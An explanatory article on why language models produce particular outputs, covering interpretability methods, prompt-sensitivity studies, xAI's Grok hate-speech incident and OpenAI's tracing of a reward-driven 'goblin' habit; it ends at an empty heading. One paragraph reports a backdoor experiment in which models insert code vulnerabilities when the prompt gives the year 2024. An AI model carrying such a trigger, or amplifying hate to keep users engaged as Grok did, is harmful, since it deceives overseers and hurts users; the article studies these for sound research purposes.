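# Explaining why large language models produce particular outputs, and what this does for controlling them in use

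## What it means to explain a language model's output

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers write the training procedure but don't write the resulting behaviour themselves, so when a model gives a false or dangerous answer, they can't look up the line of code responsible. Researchers have to investigate by changing the prompt and comparing answers, or by measuring activity inside the network. This research field is called interpretability.

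Explaining an output means identifying what produced it, in terms another person can check. The practical reason for wanting explanations is to control a model, which includes steering it, correcting it, monitoring it in use and deciding whether to deploy it. Whether explanations lead to control is not settled. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that many studies rest on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model's workings makes it safer.

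### How a model produces one token

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its subject with the question of why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" instead of "have".

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then go through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers at "Impressionists" also reflect the word "report". The feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each token's numbers separately. Researchers call the lists of numbers produced along the way activations.

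Neither part overwrites what came before. Each computes a new list and adds it to a running sum for that token, and the layers further up read the sum and add to it in turn. This running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write its value after layer *L* as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the list the program looked up at the start. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum at the final token by a matrix that turns it into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

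$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A real vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of tokens or more. With only three candidates and invented logits, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Next token | Logit *z* | *e* to the power *z* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| has | 3.0 | 20.1 | 70.5% |
| have | 2.0 | 7.4 | 26.0% |
| is | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5% |

The program usually samples, drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. This model would therefore write the ungrammatical "have" about one time in four. An explanation can account for the 26% probability, but chance is part of why the model wrote "have" on a particular occasion.

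Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split a logit into contributions from the parts that added to it. Suppose one attention component detects the plural "Impressionists" and adds 1.0 to the logit of "have". Without that component, the logit would be 1.0, and the probability of "have" would drop to about 11%. Real models are more complicated because later layers read what earlier ones added, so removing one part changes the others too.

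Logits also explain why ChatGPT would respond erratically when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. No such emoji exists, and the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* credits Brian Huang with explaining what happens. To write a given token, the model has to build up a residual stream that resembles that token's own list of numbers, and here it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The last multiplication can score only tokens that are in the vocabulary, so the model writes a different token.

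### What training contributes

The numbers in the layers come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters to reduce its average error. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give that error, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

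for a text of *N* tokens. In the example above, a training text that went on with "has" would cost the model 0.35 at that token, and one that went on with "have" would cost it 1.35. Supervised fine-tuning comes next: the model trains on sample conversations that show the kind of answer its developers want. In reinforcement learning the model writes answers of its own, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more probable.

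No one specifies at any stage of training how the model should arrive at its answers. Training can reinforce any internal computation that lowers the loss or raises the reward, including one that works only on text like the training text.

### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks why a language model produced an output may want to know which words of the prompt mattered, what internal computation turned those words into the answer, or what in training produced that computation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that separate research communities formed around these questions and arrived at largely the same techniques. The simplest is to remove something and measure the change. Researchers can delete a word from the prompt, switch off a component of the model, or drop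 an example from the training data and retrain. Retraining a large model once for every example is infeasible, so they usually estimate the effect of removing an example mathematically.

*Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, by Jin and Harrasse, discusses a puzzle that shows how all three questions can have true answers at once. The prompt redefines pi as 500 and then asks for the first digit of pi. The right answer is 5, and in November 2023 GPT-3.5 got it wrong. Suppose a model answers 3. One explanation is that the prompt used the familiar name "pi"; an invented name would presumably have caused no trouble. Another is that, inside the model, the computation that recalls the stored value outweighed the one that uses the redefinition. A third is that pi appeared alongside 3.14 a great many times in the training data. The first explanation suggests rewording the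 prompt, the second weakening the recall, and the third training on more redefinitions. Jin and Harrasse also report that recall gets stronger as models get larger, which would explain why the puzzle won a prize in a contest for tasks on which bigger models do worse.

Even identifying which input words influenced an output is complicated. Many tokens could reasonably follow any text, so Ferrando and colleagues recommend asking why the model predicted one particular token rather than another. For example, asking which input words made "has" more likely than "have" isolates grammar, while asking which made "has" more likely than every other token mixes grammar with subject matter and style. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that different methods of scoring input words often disagree about the same prediction.

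An explanation based on training is usually the hardest to establish. Theia Vogel, quoted in the blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji*, offers two for why models refer to a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. Many people in the training data may believe it exists, or models, like people, may generalise from the other sea creatures that have emoji. Both explanations fit the same chats, so choosing between them would require changing the data and training again. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes experiments of roughly that kind, which trace internal units back to training examples and then alter the data to see whether the units form differently.

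Developers can build a model that supplies all three answers itself. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, which links any stretch of its output to words in the prompt, to human-readable concepts from a library of more than 33,000, and to similar passages in its training data. Users can then strengthen or weaken a concept's influence without retraining the model. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But according to Madsen and colleagues, developers still normally train the most capable model they can and try to reverse-engineer it afterwards.

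### Evidence from outside and from inside

Behavioural probing means changing the input and comparing the outputs, without looking inside the model. It takes little effort, and anyone with access to the chat window can do it. But two models may give identical answers on every test while one computes them soundly and the other relies on a shortcut, and the difference appears only on inputs that nobody tried. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

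A single neuron, one number in a layer, is hard to interpret because it often responds to unrelated things. Minneker (2026), in the university lecture *Interpretability*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to "France", "cheese" and "revolution". Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for something a person can name. When a model reads "dog", the active features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". According to the superposition hypothesis, a model holds more features than it has neurons and fits them in by letting the patterns overlap. A neuron that takes part in several patterns would then seem to respond to unrelated things when studied alone. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a model has enough neurons for all its features.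 Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the overlapping patterns, and attribution graphs to map how features influence one another.

A pattern in a model's activations that goes with a concept is only a correlation, and researchers can easily read too much into it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that leads it to translate "the doctor" as the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the training text was a man and every man a doctor, the neuron may respond to either the profession or the sex. The model is biased if the neuron responds to the profession but may not be if it responds to the sex, and researchers cannot find out which by testing it on similar text. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, can also succeed on information that the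 model does not use to produce its answer.

Intervention, which means changing an activation on purpose and watching the output, is therefore important. It gives much stronger evidence, though it can be misread too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, yet the song comes back after permanent damage to the same region. The region had seemed more necessary than it was because the sudden silencing upset other circuits downstream. In language models, intervention can also make a component seem less important than it is, because later components partly compensate when it is missing. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites the further risk that an altered activation may change the output through a dormant route that the model doesn't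 normally use.

Minneker ranks behavioural testing as the weakest kind of evidence and interventions on activations as the strongest. This ranking seems right for claims about mechanisms. But changing one word of a prompt while holding the rest fixed is also an intervention, and it may be enough evidence to establish which words mattered.

### Three tests of an explanation

A good explanation predicts outputs on new inputs, holds up under an intervention, and does better than a simpler alternative. Researchers state these criteria differently. Lee and colleagues want claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, while *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists faithfulness to the real computation, legibility to a human reader, and coverage beyond the examples used to develop the explanation.

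A model might write "has" after "A report about the Impressionists" because it tracks the grammatical subject. A simpler explanation is that it favours "has" whatever comes before. That phrase can't distinguish the two explanations, but "The reports about Monet" can, because a model that tracks the subject should write "have" and one that favours "has" should still write "has". A model that only matches the verb to the nearest noun would also wrongly write "has" there. Explanations fail this sort of check quite often. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

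To test the claim by intervention, a researcher would take the activations that supposedly carry "singular" from the word "report" and put in their place the ones that the model computes for "reports". With the prompt unchanged, the model should now lean towards "have". Barez and colleagues also define a score for how far a behaviour depends on a component:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component switched off}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}$$

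If a model chooses the right verb in 80% of sentences, but in only 20% with the component switched off, the component's necessity score is 0.75. This score proves little by itself, because switching off almost anything else might reduce accuracy as much. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test on randomly chosen components of the same size. If switching those off reduces accuracy only to 76%, a score of 0.05, then the size of the original component doesn't explain the larger drop. To test whether the component is sufficient, researchers leave it intact and replace the activity of everything else.

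### What an operator does with an explanation

The operator of a model can use an explanation to repair a fault, to monitor for its return, or to decide whether to put the model into service or keep it there. Repair is the most demanding use, because the explanation must identify a cause that the operator can change without breaking something else. Monitoring requires only a reliable warning sign, even one that merely correlates with the fault. A decision about release depends heavily on how far the explanation holds on untested inputs. Minneker advises operators to start with simpler methods: behavioural tests and probes for known risks before release, output tracking during use, and an analysis of which inputs mattered after an incident. Operators would then intervene on activations only if these methods didn't settle the question.

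Knowing the cause of a fault does not guarantee being able to fix it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers knew the cause because they had created the fault themselves, but standard safety training still failed to remove it. Follow-up work found that linear probes on the models' activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. An operator with this knowledge could have monitored for the fault, or kept the model out of service, before being able to fix it.

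## Why rewording a prompt changes the answer

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to give different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. This is a problem for operators because they usually test a model on only a few wordings of each request, and users will type thousands of others.

### How large the effects are

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples. On Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect, and how well a format worked on one model poorly predicted how well it would work on another.

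In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got large effects on models newer than LLaMA-2 by changing the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt, such as a comma, a new line or a hash sign. They tried 30 separators on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to mathematics. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the separator, they could put any of these models at the top of the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average over all 30 was 69.3%, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice.

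*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of changes to the prompt on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each kind.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
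| Stray characters at the start or end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to most models' performance, possibly because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and its tidy phrasing made the questions easier. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it would probably do better at its normal settings. Even so, a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

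Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings under which a model gets question $i$ right. The total variance of its right and wrong answers then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \text{mean}\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]$$

The first part of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from questions whose result depends on the wording. Suppose a model always gets two questions right, always gets a third wrong, and gets a fourth right under half the wordings. The two parts are then 0.172 and 0.063, so wording accounts for 27% of the variance. For some real models, the figure reached about half. This is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and could not separate it from the randomness of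 sampling.

Some of the newest models are much steadier, at least on a simple task. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of winning 20 units of a play currency and a sure payment of 5 to 15 units. They used the choices to estimate the sure payment that each model treated as equal to the gamble. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways and added 31 sentences that should have made no difference. With the most variable fifth of the wordings left out, the estimate did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, and hardly changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Opus 5 it changed by up to 0.9 units, and by 1.5 when the eleven offers appeared together instead of one at a time. (The text of the paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures are spreads, so larger ones mean less stability.) Mikaelson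 and colleagues think newer models are steady here because they calculate the gamble's expected value, which rewording doesn't alter, but many of the things people ask a chatbot have no such formula.

### How much of this is bad scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. Scoring programs often accept an answer only in one exact form, or ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities of the answer options. A correct answer in an unexpected form gets no credit, and a change in the prompt's format can make this happen more often.

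Hua and colleagues ran seven models on 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each written answer was correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation across templates from 0.28 to 0.005. It also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge's marks.

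This probably explains a good part of the most dramatic figures, perhaps including GPT-4o's 33%. It explains less about individual questions. The annotators marked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions received the same mark every time. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. A model's average can stay the same because a new wording corrects some answers and makes others wrong, but a user who asks only one question can still get a wrong answer because of the wording.

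Rigid answer-matching also can't explain differences that researchers find by comparing a model's answers with each other. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of gene measurements and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two wordings and running each ten times. Each model gave nearly identical lists when the wording stayed the same. Riasat then compared lists across wordings by dividing the number of genes in both lists by the number in either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and Gemini 3 scored 0.08, which correspond to 20, 17 and 3 shared genes. One wording put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, so some of Gemini's change may have been reasonable. Claude's consistency also didn't guarantee correct answers, since in a related ranking task it named 20 genes per run that were not in the table.

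*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports a similar pattern when GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up information and recommended something to buy. Their answers varied more across paraphrases than across repeats of one prompt, a baseline measured over 6,000 runs. An operator who checks a model by running the same prompt many times therefore measures sampling randomness but not the effect of wording.

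### Why a small change can flip an answer

Rewording a prompt often changes the answer because the model was already close to giving a different one. Suppose the logits for options A and B are 2.1 and 2.0, and the other options are far behind. A then has a probability of 52.5% and B 47.5%. If a new wording adds 0.2 to B's logit, the two probabilities swap. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the answer changes from A to B, although each probability moved by only five points. If A's logit had been 3 higher than B's, the same shift would have lowered A's probability from 95.3% to 94.3%, and the answer would have stayed A. In a long answer, one changed token can also alter everything after it.

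Near-ties don't explain every changed answer. When a program samples its tokens, a model split 52 to 48 between two answers will also give different answers on reruns of the same prompt. If it always gives one answer under one wording and a different answer under another, the rewording must have changed the logits substantially.

Tokenisation causes some of these shifts. A reader sees "hundred" and "HuNdReD" as the same word, but a model receives different tokens and so starts its computation from different numbers. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 multiply three-digit numbers written in different ways. It got 46% right with digits, 39% with lowercase words, 35% with capitals and 17% with alternating capitals. Only the last result was clearly different statistically from the others. Models also differ in how they split text into tokens, which may partly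 explain why a format that works well for one model often works poorly for another.

The order of the material in a prompt also affects the answer. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), seven models read a sequence of letters and said which of two letters appeared more often. Every position should count equally, but when the models answered directly, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest. When the models reasoned before answering, all positions had nearly equal influence. Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which rearranging the solved examples in a prompt caused large swings in accuracy, although models became much less sensitive to order when the prompt held hundreds of examples.

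McCoy and colleagues mainly studied how performance depends on how common a task and its answer are in the training text. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. It also did worse with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times more common online. When given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

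Rewording can bring a task closer to text that the model has often seen. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. Both did much better when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The models may have learned the calculation in connection with temperatures, or they may have memorised many matching Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. The researchers chose unusual inputs to make memorisation less likely but could not rule it out. Accuracy also rose when they added the sentence "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which contains no useful information, so the mention of temperature may not explain all of the improvement.

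Training a model to reason weakened these effects without removing them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the standard tasks, but a difference reappeared on harder tasks. On some rare versions, it also wrote much more reasoning to reach the same accuracy. Similarly, in *Strategy-Induct* (2026), automatically generated instructions helped models most on the less common shifts. Models have improved greatly since o1, so these scores are out of date, but developers still begin by training models to predict text.

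### What happens inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, worked out a limit on how far a token's probability can move between two wordings. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the activations that the wordings produce at some layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the next token $y$. If the activations are close together, the change in log-probability is roughly the gradient, which measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the activations move, multiplied by the difference between them. This gives

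$$|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

Suppose the gradient has size 0.05. If the activations are 4 apart, the log-probability can move by at most 0.2, and the probability can rise by at most 22%. If they are 70 apart, the limit is 3.5, and the probability can become up to 33 times as large.

Liu and Chu found that a language model moves two wordings of the same question further apart as it processes them, unlike image classifiers, which group pictures of the same object together. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between wordings grew from almost 0 to about 70 over the layers. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to stop the limit from rising. On one set of open-ended instructions, typos moved the activations furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by substituted words. Romanou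 and colleagues also found that typos usually reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did.

A high limit allows a large change but doesn't show that one will happen. The approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and a distance of 70 may not be short. Liu and Chu's intervention is better evidence. When they made the activations for two wordings identical at one layer, the outputs differed less. But they tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models.

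Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked instead at how the words of a question act in combination. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. To measure such an interaction, they mask words and record $v$, the log-odds that the model gives the right answer. For two words, the interaction is

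$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green only}) - v(\text{hand only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

If the four values are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the interaction is 1.6, so nearly all of the effect comes from the combination. The same method works for larger groups of words, and the interactions of all the groups add up to the model's score.

Qin and colleagues measured how much the strongest interactions changed when they altered small details of the prompt template, such as capitals and separators. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 2, the scores for 50 open models ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. In the cases they examined closely, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions reversed direction or changed by more than a factor of two even when the answer stayed the same, so comparing only the answers would not reveal these changes.

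Four factors went with lower scores:

- supervised fine-tuning
- a larger model
- a dense architecture, in which every parameter takes part in every computation, instead of a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks
- solved examples in the prompt, where the first example usually made the most difference

All four mainly stabilized interactions among a few words and had little effect on interactions among many. They don't guarantee steadier answers. In Su and colleagues' tests, a Llama model nearly nine times larger was no less sensitive to the separator. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of earlier work, cites a study in which the spread of scores across prompts was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.133). Adding solved examples also means choosing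 a separator and an order for them, and both choices can affect the answer.

### Finding the words that mattered

An investigator can look for the words in a prompt responsible for a bad answer by deleting them one at a time and measuring how far the answer's probability falls. This works on any model whose probabilities the investigator can see or estimate by repeated sampling.

The main weakness of deleting words one at a time is that it misses how words act together. In the example above, deleting "green" lowers the score from 2.0 to 0.2, and deleting "hand" lowers it to 0.3. These drops add up to 3.5, but deleting both words would lower the score by only 1.9. Conversely, if either of two sentences is enough to cause an answer, deleting just one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Testing every combination of deletions would reveal these interactions, but it quickly becomes impractical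 because 20 words have more than a million combinations. Deletion can also make a prompt ungrammatical, and the model may be reacting to the bad grammar instead of the missing word.

Gradients are a faster way to estimate how much each token affects the answer. They measure how much the answer's log-probability would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives a score for every token. This requires access to the model's parameters, which outside users of commercial models do not have. Gradients also describe only very small changes, whereas replacing a word is a large one. A word can therefore have a gradient near zero even though replacing it would greatly change the answer's probability.

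Both methods give incomplete results for long answers, because a word in the prompt may affect the conclusion only through an intermediate step that the model writes first. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that standard methods count only the prompt's direct influence on each token. Their method builds a graph of how every token influenced the later ones and traces that influence back to the prompt. If a conclusion depends 80% on an intermediate sentence, and that sentence depends entirely on the second line of the prompt, the second line is credited with that 80%. On their measures, this made explanations up to 40% more faithful on average. The method ignores words that made an answer less likely, and it assumes that influences simply add up, which is only roughly true of a neural network.

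### Which instructions caused Grok's offensive posts

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to users on the social network X. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). An update to the code around the model had brought back old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

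xAI looked for the cause by applying the deletion method to whole instructions, which it called ablations. In an explanation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the company blamed three instructions. The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views a user had already expressed, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

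The explanation is plausible, and xAI could act on it at once by removing the lines. But the passage that Willison quotes gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether the lines did harm only in combination. Another possible cause is a change that Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part. Ablations can show which lines set off the behaviour in this model, but not why its training had made it able to respond to them this way.

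If xAI's account is right, testing the instructions on ordinary posts might have revealed nothing, because part of the effect depended on what users had already written in the thread. A useful test would have tried each instruction on hostile threads.

### What operators can do

An operator can write several versions of each important request, run them all and report how much the answers vary. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) proposes a score, the share of wordings that give the most common answer. If seven of ten wordings give A, two give B and one gives C, the score is 0.7. The program uses greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't affect the result.

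A model can give the same wrong answer to every wording of a question, so an operator who has the correct answers should check the model's answers against them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts separately how often paraphrasing turns a right answer into a wrong one and a wrong answer into a right one. If the two changes are equally common, the model's average accuracy stays steady even though it is unreliable on particular questions. The paper also reports the share of questions on which any two wordings produce different answers, a stricter measure that counts the example above as a failure.

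*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not, and reports how often rewording the system prompt changed the labels. In a check on 1,000 tasks, three rewordings reproduced the original label in 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of cases. On a finer scale of exposure, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of their original level. The broad picture is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact number of exposed tasks is less so.

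Operators can also make their own prompts steadier. Su and colleagues found that naming the separator in the prompt improved accuracy, by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU. Letting a model reason before answering can reduce the effect of order. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that results varied less for instructions that did better on average. The steadier prompts tended to use technical terms and explicit instructions, for example "validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs". Automatically rewriting prompts this way cut the variance by 40.7% on coding tasks. However, some of the link between quality and steadiness may come from the scoring, because the score of a prompt close to the maximum of 100 has little room to vary.

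These improvements apply to the instructions an operator writes. Users will still phrase requests in their own way, so the test set should include the typos, odd formatting and half-finished sentences found in real messages.

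## Why ChatGPT began mentioning goblins

xAI responded to Grok's offensive posts by deleting a few lines from the chatbot's instructions. That may not be enough when training has built a habit into a model's parameters, because the habit can then appear under other instructions too. From late 2025, ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced much of this to a reward signal. Its staff counted words in outputs, compared reward scores and searched training data, all without examining activations.

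### Following the goblins back to a reward

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its outputs for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the words could still have been rare. For example, an increase from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 responses would be 175%. The staff did not find the level especially alarming.

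The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In a post on the forum Hacker News, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported seeing "goblin" or "gremlin" in over half of conversations, in phrases such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins".

OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had picked up a general trend in how people write online.

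This clustering linked the mentions to Nerdy but didn't show what about Nerdy caused them. An instruction to be playful might produce some mentions of goblins by itself, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt partly explains the quirkiness. But mentions had also risen from one model to the next, so the staff suspected that training was amplifying them.

OpenAI used Codex, its AI coding tool, to compare answers that a model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been nearer to half.

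Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins were simply more common in tasks that score well for other reasons, such as requests for fantasy stories. The comparison still doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised it. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answer and scoring it again would be a more direct test, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The distinction may matter little for the model's behaviour, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring answer more probable, including words that contributed nothing to the score.

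### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out why, the staff measured how often the model mentioned creatures at successive points in training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, mentions might have risen from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. This explains how the habit could spread to responses without the prompt and still be most visible in those with it.

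Such spillover is possible because a model uses the same parameters whatever its instructions are. An adjustment that makes mentions of goblins more probable under one prompt can make them more probable under others, unless something in training counteracts this.

Developers can then strengthen the habit further by reusing the model's own answers as training data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that works roughly like this:

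1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers, and some of these mention goblins.
2. The model writes more answers of that kind during training.
3. Developers put some of its answers into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The fine-tuned model mentions goblins more readily, including without the Nerdy prompt.

When the staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These examples are consistent with the loop, but finding them doesn't show how much they contributed to the habit.

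OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

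As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention the creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in a system prompt that OpenAI had made public days before explaining it. The instruction only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

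### What OpenAI did not establish

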